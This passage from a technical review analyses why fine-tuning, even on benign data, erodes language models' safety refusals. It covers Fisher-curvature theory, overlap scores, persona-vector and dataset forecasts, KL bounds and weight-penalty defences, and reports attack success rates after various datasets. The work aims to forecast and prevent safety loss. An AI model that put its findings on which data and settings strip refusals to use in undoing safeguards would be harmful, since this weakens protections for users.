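Springer and colleagues have the most detailed theory. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and damage by how far this average falls. If the aligned model already gives every response its ideal probability, the damage equals the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on safety prompts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero when they are identical, so it has no slope at w_0. Its curvature there is the Fisher matrix F, which gives the earlier approximation ½dᵀFd.

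The theory adds three conditions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition. The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and Pv is the part of a vector v that lies along them.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** F has a few large eigenvalues, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε. Safety therefore depends on only a few directions.
- **Initial orthogonality:** ‖P g_U‖ ≤ ε, so the first steps of fine-tuning almost miss the sensitive directions.
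- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½ P H_U g_U‖ ≥ γ, where γ is positive. As training continues, the curvature of the user loss turns the path towards the sensitive directions, as happened with dataset C.

Under gradient flow, d is about −t g_U + ½t² H_U g_U. The first term has almost no sensitive part, and the sensitive part of the second grows with t². Leaving out terms of order t³,

‖F^½ P d‖ ≥ ½γt² − ε√λ_max t

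where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. If ε is negligible, squaring and halving gives damage of at least about ⅛γ²t⁴. Twice as much training then does sixteen times as much damage.

Springer and colleagues offer this as an explanation for sudden safety failures. But when t is small, t⁴ is much smaller than t², so damage under this law starts more slowly than in the ordinary case, where the user gradient points partly along the sensitive directions from the beginning and damage grows with t².

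The law also holds only under narrow conditions. Besides the earlier assumption about the starting model, it requires gradient flow, whereas real fine-tuning uses Adam and random batches. Training must be short enough for the expansions to hold but longer than 2ε√λ_max/γ, because before that the bound is negative. An appendix extends the law to cases where the sensitive directions rotate during training, but only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

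The paper's proof also has a gap. It subtracts the error in the quadratic approximation, which is of order t³, from a term of order t⁴ and concludes that the damage is of order t⁴. At short times, however, the t³ error is larger than the t⁴ term. A change to the two-weight example shows that this gap matters. Let the safety loss be 50(x + ¼y²)², which has a valley with a curved floor, and train on dataset C. All three conditions hold with ε = 0, and the slope, curvature and coupling at w_0 are the same as for the straight valley 50x². But at t = 0.1 the damage is about a thousand times smaller than in the straight valley, because the training path happens to follow the curved floor. Fourth-power growth is therefore not inevitable, although the paper argues that it is. It is still plausible when the safety loss is close to quadratic.

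Even a correct law of this kind might cover only a small part of a real run. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the Llama model's attack success rate was 75.4% after 25 steps, and 71.2% after a run with 5,000 examples and fifty times as many steps. By this measure, most of the damage occurred in the first 25 steps.

### A score that needs the finished weights

Springer and colleagues' experiments don't measure γ or track how damage grows over time. They test the quadratic approximation, using a quantity called the overlap score:

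overlap score = dᵀFd

Apart from the factor of ½, this is the predicted damage. F is computed from gradients on 100 safe responses. The full matrix F would be far too large to store, so the method treats each weight matrix separately and uses random projections to compress each of its gradients, and its change during fine-tuning, down to 4,096 numbers.

They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

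| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to do harm | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
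| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In the runs that updated all the weights, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful answers, and the three benign datasets had much lower ones. The selected Alpaca examples did about as much harm as the bad advice, but the score did not clearly separate them from the benign data. The maths problems, one of the benign datasets, did nearly as much harm to the Qwen model as the selected Alpaca examples, despite their low score.

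Under LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which a Fisher matrix from the original model doesn't cover.

As computed in the paper, the overlap score depends on d, the total change in the weights, which is unknown until training has finished. The paper nevertheless presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the dataset and a stored Fisher matrix. Once training has finished, a provider can test the model directly by sending it 520 harmful requests and reading the answers. The score might help explain why safety failed, but these experiments don't show that it could have predicted the failure.

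Turning it into a forecast would be fairly easy. One option is to replace d with −t g_U, or with the change in weights after a few steps of training. Springer and colleagues say that estimating the second-order terms is too expensive at present, but the coupling for a single dataset doesn't require any large matrix. If s is the gradient on one safety example, then F is the average of ssᵀ, and for any direction v

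vᵀFv = average of (s · v)²

The direction H_U g_U comes from comparing two user gradients, one at w_0 and one after a very small step. This takes about as much compute as a few passes over the data, but rounding errors could be a problem at the low numerical precision common in training.

The data and w_0 alone are not enough for a complete forecast, because the damage also depends on the training method. The 100 Alpaca examples that made Guo and colleagues' Llama model unsafe under full fine-tuning did no such damage under LoRA.

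### How concentrated is safety?

The theory requires safety to depend on a few directions. Guo and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the Fisher matrix for refusals with the one for correct answers to science questions. They estimated each Fisher matrix in blocks, one per weight matrix, and divided the largest eigenvalue by the sum of the 64 largest. The ratio was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, where the ratios were 0.718 and 0.223.

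This fits the low-rank condition, but part of the difference might arise because refusals tend to resemble each other, whereas the answers to science questions vary. If 100 examples have almost the same response, their gradients will point in similar directions, and the largest eigenvalue will dominate whether or not the model stores safety in a special way.

The 11.2-fold increase in the last layer's safety curvature after fine-tuning also looks specific to safety. In a separate model trained on the science questions, the corresponding increase was only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. When they copied the final layer's activation from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, it restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final activation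 almost entirely determines the next word.

Their measurements also give a reason to doubt forecasts based on F at w_0. Extra safety training made the largest eigenvalues in most layers about a hundred times smaller. Under the quadratic approximation, the same movement along those directions should do about a hundredth of the damage. But benign fine-tuning still raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%, not far short of the original model's 75.4%. Attack success isn't proportional to the safety loss, and the two models may not have moved in the same way. Even so, a forecast that changes a hundredfold when the outcome changes so little would not be much use for comparing models.

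Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether the sensitive directions are specific to safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers. Both updates had about the same share of their squared length along the alignment directions. On its own, that part of the maths update improved maths more than a random part of equal size did, and that part of the harmful update likewise did more harm. The extra harm was small. For the 1B Llama model, with three-quarters of the directions kept, average harmfulness was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls.

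In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, and that safety is entangled with everything else the model learns.

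This is stronger evidence against defences that block certain directions than against forecasts. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from the change in weights during alignment rather than from the Fisher matrix, and a Fisher-based forecast doesn't require the sensitive directions to be exclusive to safety. If safety depends on directions that every task uses, ordinary fine-tuning is even more likely to damage it. But the initial orthogonality condition is then less plausible, and an overlap score might flag any dataset that teaches the model a lot. Comparing subspaces also ignores sign, so it treats movement towards refusal the same as movement away from it.

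Whether safety looks concentrated also depends on the coordinates. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the most safety-relevant weights of a Llama-2-7B model before fine-tuning it. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced their measure of unsafe behaviour from 53.8 to 34.0, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4. They then rotated the coordinates using the model's activations on safety data, and freezing 10% of the new coordinates reduced the measure to 14.7. So safety can be spread over many individual weights and still be fairly concentrated in other directions.

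### When similarity makes the damage worse

Comparing activations takes less computation than comparing gradients. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* computes the cosine similarity between safety examples and user examples, using the activation at each example's last token. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2 base models on general chat data together with one of several sets of safety examples. They chose some sets for their similarity to a particular user dataset, some for their dissimilarity and some at random. They then fine-tuned each model on the user dataset and used another model to judge what share of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests were unsafe.

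| Model and user data | 5,000 similar safety examples | 5,000 random | 5,000 dissimilar | All 7,700 or so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

In every row, dissimilar safety data gave the safest model, apart from the one that used all the safety data. The biggest difference between the similar and dissimilar sets is 10.3 points, but part of it may have existed before fine-tuning. At that stage, the 13B models with similar safety data averaged 16.7% unsafe answers across the user datasets, and those with dissimilar data averaged 10.3%. The amount of safety data also mattered more than its similarity. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random set did worse on Alpaca than either the similar or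 the dissimilar set, which doesn't fit the explanation.

The direction of the effect is surprising from a federated point of view. In federated theory, clients cause trouble by being different, whereas here the user data did more harm when they resembled the safety data. The structure of the gradient suggests why. For one linear layer and one token, the gradient is the product δvᵀ, where v is the activation entering the layer and δ is the error signal coming back from the loss. The inner product of a safety gradient and a user gradient is then

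(δ_S · δ_U)(v_S · v_U)

When two examples have similar activations, the second factor is large and each example strongly affects the other's loss. The first factor determines whether that effect raises or lowers the loss. Two clients with unrelated activations hardly affect each other in this layer, however much their desired outputs differ. Activation similarity may therefore indicate how much damage is possible, but not whether it will happen.

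The main experiment keeps the user data fixed and changes the safety data, so it doesn't test forecasts for different user datasets. As the paper suggests, a provider could use the method to choose between several aligned models for a given customer, but it would need access to the data used to align each model.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does vary the user data. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activation and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster dominated by requests for lists. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. A cluster from Dolly gave a similar result. Uniform datasets may be more dangerous because their gradients don't cancel, which makes g_U long. But the experiment used only one selected cluster from each dataset, so the effect of uniformity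 is hard to separate from the effect of lists.

### Projecting data onto a persona

Persona vectors are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as "evil". Chen and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, proposed a way to forecast how a whole dataset will shift a trait. They average the activations for the training answers and project the average onto the persona vector. They then subtract the same projection for the answers the model would have given on its own. A large positive difference suggests that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait. The DataShield score described earlier applies nearly the same calculation to single examples.

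*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. That shift, like the overlap score, can only be measured after training, so only the projection of the data onto the vector could serve as a forecast. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that such vectors can identify the training data that will cause a trait, and reports better accuracy from combining them with gradients.

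The connection between activations and outcomes seems to depend on how the model is trained. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), LoRA moved a 32B Qwen model along the persona direction, but the shift's alignment with that direction weakened as LoRA rank increased and changed sign under full fine-tuning. Because the training data were identical, a projection of the data would have given the same forecast for all these runs.

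In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do not use the persona vector. (This team is separate from the two led by a Wang in earlier sections.) They average the model's activations over the whole dataset, multiply the average by a number α and add the result to the original model's activations while it responds to harmful requests. The forecast is the share of responses that are unsafe.

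Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses 40.8% of the time before fine-tuning. The method correctly forecast a rise for all four datasets in the safety test, but got their order badly wrong. The forecasts were highest for two sets of ordinary instructions, at 52.1% and 47.3%, but fine-tuning on these raised the rate least, to 44.9% and 41.9%. Secure code raised it most, to 47.9%, compared with a forecast of 45.1%. In a test of biases, the method forecast that the model would name New York as its favourite place 83.0% of the time, but after training it did so 3.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the outcome after training, nobody could choose α this way before training.

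### Having a language model read the dataset

The largest forecasting study so far, *Alignment Forecasting*, uses no gradients and little information about the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the team behind persona vectors) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The task was to predict whether fine-tuning would clearly increase each behaviour for each model and dataset.

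In Chen and colleagues' best method, a language model searches the dataset for corrupting patterns and rates how coherently the dataset pushes towards a given behaviour. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: this rating, the dataset's highest rating for any behaviour, how often the behaviour had emerged in earlier runs, and how often the target model already shows it. They trained the regression on weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets that were not in the training data.

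The forecasts had an AUC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Leading models that made the forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The improvement is smaller for the accuracy of the probabilities. The forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always predicting 22%, which is roughly the share of combinations in the test that were positive. Chen and colleagues also found that the identity of the dataset explained more of the variation than the model or the type of behaviour, which is encouraging for forecasting from data.

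However, the study counts a behaviour as having emerged only if it increases by more than the model's usual drift after benign fine-tuning. This is reasonable for detecting data with a hidden flaw, but it leaves out the erosion that ordinary data causes, which is most of the problem that concerns us here. The study also measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used their ratings to filter a real dataset, the models usually improved on these questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

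### A test of the federated measures

No published study appears to have regressed safety erosion on a standard federated measure of dissimilarity. The closest theoretical work is *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), which considers fine-tuning with the safety loss as a constraint. It gives an upper bound on the model's shortfall at the user's task, which can increase when the safety data and the task call for very different outputs. Because this bound is on lost capability, it doesn't forecast how much safety the model will lose.

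A direct test would need many more datasets than the seven in Springer and colleagues' experiments. With seven, a correlation of 0.7 could easily be due to chance, since the usual 5% significance threshold is about 0.75. With fifty, the threshold drops to about 0.28. Nearly all the datasets should be benign, because a few openly harmful ones can produce a strong correlation even if the forecast does not help distinguish between ordinary datasets. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit with seven fine-tuning datasets and built-in safety tests, would be a convenient starting point. However, its attack success rate counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the test would need a better way to judge whether answers are harmful.

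For every dataset and model, the researchers would compute these quantities at w_0, before any training:

| Predictor | Extra work needed | What the theory suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, ‖g_U‖ | One pass over the user data | A baseline for the others |
| Gradient dissimilarity, ¼‖g_U − g_S‖² | One pass over the safety data | Adds nothing to length if g_S is close to zero |
| Slope term, −g_S · g_U | None | Matters if safety training left a large gradient |
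| Hessian dissimilarity, δ | Many passes over both datasets | Nearly the same for every user dataset if safety has the sharpest direction |
| Safety curvature along the user gradient, g_UᵀFg_U | Separate gradients for each safety example | The main predictor of early damage |
| Coupling, ‖F^½ H_U g_U‖ | One more user gradient after a tiny step | Identifies datasets that do damage later |

The two measures at the shared optimum, ζ_* and ρ, are missing because nobody knows that optimum before training.

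The researchers would then fine-tune each model and record the rise in safety loss on new refusal examples and the change in attack success. They would repeat every run with several seeds, since Fraser and colleagues found that the seed alone could change compliance by nine points. Some of the harmful requests should imitate the format of the user's data, because *Knowingly Wrong* describes work in which misaligned models passed general tests but misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training data.

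The baselines should include the number of steps, the learning rate, the batch size and whether training updates all the weights. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk of task-specific fine-tuning because they used low learning rates. If the fifty datasets differ in size, a predictor could appear to work only because larger datasets mean more training steps.

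If the quadratic approximation is right, the test can check more than a ranking. For plain gradient descent with g_S close to zero, it implies

log(rise in safety loss) ≈ log ½ + 2 log t + log(g_UᵀFg_U)

with no coefficients left to fit. A regression should therefore find slopes of 2 and 1. Springer and colleagues' law would appear as a slope near 4 on log t within a single run, after the first few steps and before the damage levels off.

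A second round of measurements would follow a short probe of perhaps five steps with the real optimiser. If d_5 is the change in weights so far and the path stays straight, the forecast for K steps is

(K/5)² × ½ d_5ᵀ F d_5

The five-step probe accounts for Adam and LoRA, unlike measures of g_U at w_0. But a provider that has run five steps can also measure the safety loss directly and extrapolate. The Fisher matrix is worth computing only if it improves on this simpler forecast. The probe's length also matters, because five steps is already a fifth of the shortest runs by Guo and colleagues.

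Finally, the researchers would fit the regression on some models and datasets and test it on others, as Chen and colleagues did. The test set should include a model from a developer not represented in the training set and a model stronger than any in the training set. The federated measures would pass if adding them to gradient length and the training settings clearly improved the forecasts on the test set. The derivation at w_0 suggests that gradient dissimilarity will fail this test and that g_UᵀFg_U has a better chance, at least for short runs with small steps.

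## Does a larger move in weights or loss mean less safe behaviour?

Federated learning theory bounds how far training moves a model's weights and how much a loss rises, but people who use the model care whether it still refuses to help with fraud or malware. The theory can predict this only if a larger move in the weights means a larger change in the model's outputs on harmful requests, and a larger change in those outputs means more harmful answers. Both relationships are weaker than such a prediction requires.

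### Distance in the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changed a model's weights only minimally, but in a way that acted specifically on unsafe inputs. They mainly studied small synthetic models, with supporting tests on Llama. If such a small change is enough to make a model refuse unsafe requests, another small change might be enough to undo that.

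In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to the aligned checkpoint. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the checkpoint hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of responses that a moderation model flagged as harmful rose from 8% to 73%. Ordinary training on a benign task moved the weights by more than 2, which is more than twice as far. Limiting the change in activations instead of the change in weights gave a similar result.

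In this stress test, the training was designed to find harmful weights within the limit, which ordinary fine-tuning is not. The result still undermines any guarantee based on distance alone, as well as the assumption behind defences such as Lisa, which penalise distance from a reference checkpoint. Wang and colleagues, who developed the SQSD score, likewise argue that benign fine-tuning gradually moves a model in a dangerous direction, which measuring only the size of the move would miss.

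In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several measures of change on a toy problem. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows the fraction of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained.

| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
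| KL divergence from the original outputs | 0.96 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance is similar to the overlap score from the previous section, and it did no better than a distance that ignores the Fisher matrix. This is discouraging for forecasts based on dᵀFd, although forgetting a clothing task is not the same as forgetting to refuse.

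### The same data in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary training. They generated 1,000 harmless prompts with answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version using LoRA. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Since the content was the same, any difference in the results should come mainly from the language. The table shows how often three of the models complied with unsafe requests in English, averaged over three seeds.

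| Model | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The fall for Qwen3-0.6B is probably not an improvement in safety, because the model also became less willing to answer harmless requests.

Hawkins and colleagues measured internal change by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, at a layer about 80% of the way through the model. They reduced this difference to two dimensions and calculated how far fine-tuning had moved it. English data caused the largest movement in five of the six models, but the English-tuned versions often stayed closest to the original rate of compliance.

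The relationship between movement and safety also varied by model. In both Llama models, compliance increased most after the smallest movements. In the 4B Gemma and Qwen models, refusals increased after small movements, and compliance was near its original level after larger ones. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern. A rule that more movement means less safety would have failed in all three families.

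With only nine languages per model, these patterns are uncertain. The prompts used to measure movement were also in English, which might be why English data moved the activations most. Training on Hindi raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance with English requests by 16 points, while its compliance with Hindi requests fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. This is hard to explain with any measure of distance, because the same change in weights made the model less safe in one language and apparently safer in another.

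Changes in general ability were no better a guide to unsafe compliance. As unsafe compliance rose, scores on a short version of MMLU rose in some models and fell in others.

### Divergence between outputs

The KL divergence predicted forgetting best in the toy problem, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it also explained 71% of the variation in forgetting when they fine-tuned language models. They measured it on the new task, so a developer would not need any of the old data. They tested general abilities such as common sense and coding, but not refusals.

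Later studies found weaker links. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs per combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear relationship for one training method and none for another.

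For safety, it makes more sense to measure the divergence on harmful requests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss of performance on an old task is limited by the KL divergence on that task's own prompts. Applied to refusals, the same argument gives

|change in attack success rate| ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, averaged over the harmful requests. The reasoning is short. A judge sees only the response, so its verdicts can't change by more than the distribution of responses does, and Pinsker's inequality limits that change to √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. In the other direction, the rise from 6.2% to 75.4% in the Llama model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned would require a divergence of at least 0.96. (This assumes that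 the test samples responses from the same distributions that the KL divergence compares.)

The bound is too loose for typical fine-tuning. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tried 48 combinations of data, learning rate and training method, and most produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. If the divergence on harmful requests is similar, even 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over a 100-token response, which is large enough that the bound allows any change in attack success.

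The measured relationship is more useful than the bound. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that a score for safe responses fell as the divergence grew, in models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and that larger models lost less. They also trained some starting models so that every model within a certain divergence of them would keep a high safety score. After fine-tuning, these lost less safety than conventionally trained models at the same divergence. A forecast therefore has to account for the starting model as well as how far its outputs have moved.

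### Refusals that return quickly

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its general knowledge intact. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, its attack success rate rose by 56 percentage points, but its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. The contrast was weaker for Llama, whose margin over the 25% MMLU score expected from guessing shrank by nearly a third.

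Between 100 and 5,000 examples, however, Llama kept changing while its attack success rate changed little. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score had dropped to 28.0%, barely above chance, but its attack success rate was slightly lower than after 100. In a version of the model that had learnt to refuse through preference training, attack success rose from zero to 67.0% after 100 examples and was 67.9% after 5,000.

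Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them. They converted each layer's activations into scores for the next word and compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Reversing the final-layer swap that restored 96.9% of the refusal margin made the aligned model favour compliance, though such a swap would probably work for most behaviours.

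A model's continued ability to recognise harmful requests is also limited evidence that it will refuse them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that a model's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones after it had stopped refusing, but that models with no safety training separated them almost as well. This ability seems to come from pretraining, and safety training teaches the model to refuse the requests it recognises as harmful.

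*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) also provides evidence that training can damage the refusal signal itself. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the directions in its activations that produce refusals. During training, harmful prompts activated these directions less and less, and the directions rotated. Both changes closely followed the rise in attack success. Harmful data may do a different kind of damage than benign data does.

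The best evidence for Guo and colleagues' view is how easily refusals return. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on just ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without further training, starting each response with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model with less.

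The repair also took much less training than the damage. With the settings Guo and colleagues give, ten safety examples amount to about ten training steps, at a fifth of the learning rate used for the 25 steps that broke the model. The repaired model's attack success rate is zero, yet its weights are probably still nearly as far from the aligned checkpoint as the broken model's.

Quick recovery could also mean that refusing is easy to learn from scratch. Using the same ten examples to train a model that has never learnt to refuse would help tell these explanations apart. The repaired model might also refuse too much. Guo and colleagues checked its general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which don't test whether it now refuses harmless requests.

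### Why attack success behaves like a switch

A model can move steadily towards compliance for some time without giving any more harmful answers. The refusal margin m, defined earlier as the log-probability of refusing minus that of answering, helps explain why. If the model always gives its more probable response, it refuses a request whenever m is above zero, whether m is 0.1 or 10. The attack success rate is then the share of requests whose margin is below zero.

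Suppose the margins start in a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and each training step lowers them all by 0.3.

| Training steps | Average margin | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 20 | −1.4 | 82% |
| 25 | −2.9 | 97% |

The margin falls at a constant rate, but attack success barely changes at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. Springer and colleagues cite studies in which models stay stable for several steps and then fail rapidly. They attribute such failures to accelerating damage, but here the same pattern appears without acceleration.

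The sketch also suggests why a few safety examples can reduce attack success so much. Refusals tend to start in similar ways, so learning to refuse one request probably raises the margin on many others. Adding 4.5 to every margin after step 20 would lower attack success from 82% to 2%.

A linear predictor of attack success can fail badly on such a curve. A line through the first two rows of the table would predict 9% after 25 steps, but the true figure is 97%. A predictor fitted only to datasets that had already destroyed most refusals would predict that further damage hardly affects attack success.

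The starting rate can't correct for this, because it doesn't show how much margin is left. Guo and colleagues' two Llama models with extra safety training both started at zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 benign examples raised the rate to 85.7% in one and 59.6% in the other. A predictor should estimate the change in margin first, then convert it into attack success with an S-shaped curve fitted to the starting model.

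### How accurate could a predictor be?

Even a perfect account of how data affect safety would not predict every test result. Fraser and colleagues ran a safety test five times on the same model, and the results varied more after fine-tuning than before. With responses sampled at random, one fine-tuned model criticised the user for an abusive request in one run and carried it out in another. The switch-like curve would produce this pattern, because fine-tuning moves more requests close to the point where a small difference changes the outcome.

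The largest gap between training seeds, as noted earlier, was nine percentage points over five runs. If results vary in a bell-shaped way, five runs typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 3.9 points. No predictor that ignores the seed could have a smaller typical error on single runs. The highest possible R² is

R²_max = V / (V + s²/n)

where V is the variance in the true effects of different datasets, s is the standard deviation between seeds, and n is the number of runs averaged for each dataset. With s at 3.9 points, this gives:

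| Standard deviation of true effects between datasets | Highest R², one run each | Highest R², average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 5 points | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 3 points | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Noise matters a lot when the datasets are all benign, but hardly at all when they range from harmless to openly harmful. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2 on three benign datasets led to harmfulness rates between 12.1% and 18.8%, with a standard deviation across datasets of about 3.4 points. With one run per dataset, noise could account for so much of that spread that a predictor with an R² of 0.4 might be close to perfect.

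These limits are somewhat pessimistic because they use the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, but they leave out systematic errors by the judge. The judge in that study agreed well but not perfectly with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. If it consistently mislabels one style of answer, extra runs won't correct the error, and a predictor may learn to forecast the judge's mistakes.

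### Which measure should a forecast target?

The attack success rate is closest to what users and regulators care about, and it can be compared with a limit such as 5%. But it is a poor target for fitting a model because it is noisy, is flat at both ends, and can change in opposite directions in different languages. It also counts every non-refusal as equally bad, including harmless ones.

The theory describes the safety loss, f_S, which changes smoothly and takes only one pass over a fixed set of refusals to compute, with no judge. But it depends on how those refusals are worded. If fine-tuning on customer letters teaches a model to refuse more formally, the loss may rise even though the model is just as safe.

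In their theoretical analysis, Guo and colleagues define safety damage as the fine-tuned model's divergence from the aligned model's outputs on harmful requests. A provider can estimate this without writing ideal refusals, by sampling responses from the aligned model once and calculating how much less probable they are under the fine-tuned model. The result equals the rise in safety loss when the safety examples are the aligned model's own responses. Two of the doubtful assumptions behind the quadratic forecast, that the safety gradient is zero and that the curvature equals the Fisher matrix, then hold by definition.

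Divergence still increases with harmless rewording, and it is measured against the aligned model even where that model was unsafe. If the original model answered 6% of harmful requests, learning to refuse them would count as damage. A provider could remove those requests from the sample and test them separately.

Divergence on harmful requests therefore seems the best quantity to predict from the gradients and curvature in the experiment proposed in the previous section. The researchers could then fit a curve that predicts attack success from divergence for each starting model, with tests in every language the model will serve. To decide whether to accept a dataset, a provider needs only the probability that attack success will exceed its limit. That is easier to forecast than the exact rate when most datasets would put attack success well above or well below that limit.

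## Do proximal terms and weight penalties preserve safety?

A provider can change how it trains even if it can't predict how much a dataset will damage a model's safety. The simplest correction for drift in federated learning is a proximal term, a penalty on moving the weights far from a reference checkpoint.

### What FedProx does to local steps

FedProx comes from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*. In each round, client i starts from the shared weights w_t and minimises

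f_i(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

In this section ρ is the strength of the penalty, not the average drift. Each local step becomes

w ← w − η[∇f_i(w) + ρ(w − w_t)]

In FedProx, a client's first step is the same as in FedAvg because w still equals w_t. After that, the penalty pulls the client's weights back toward w_t with a force that grows with distance. The weights settle where this pull balances the client's own gradient, even if training continues. With ρ = 0 and the same number of steps for every client, FedProx is identical to FedAvg.

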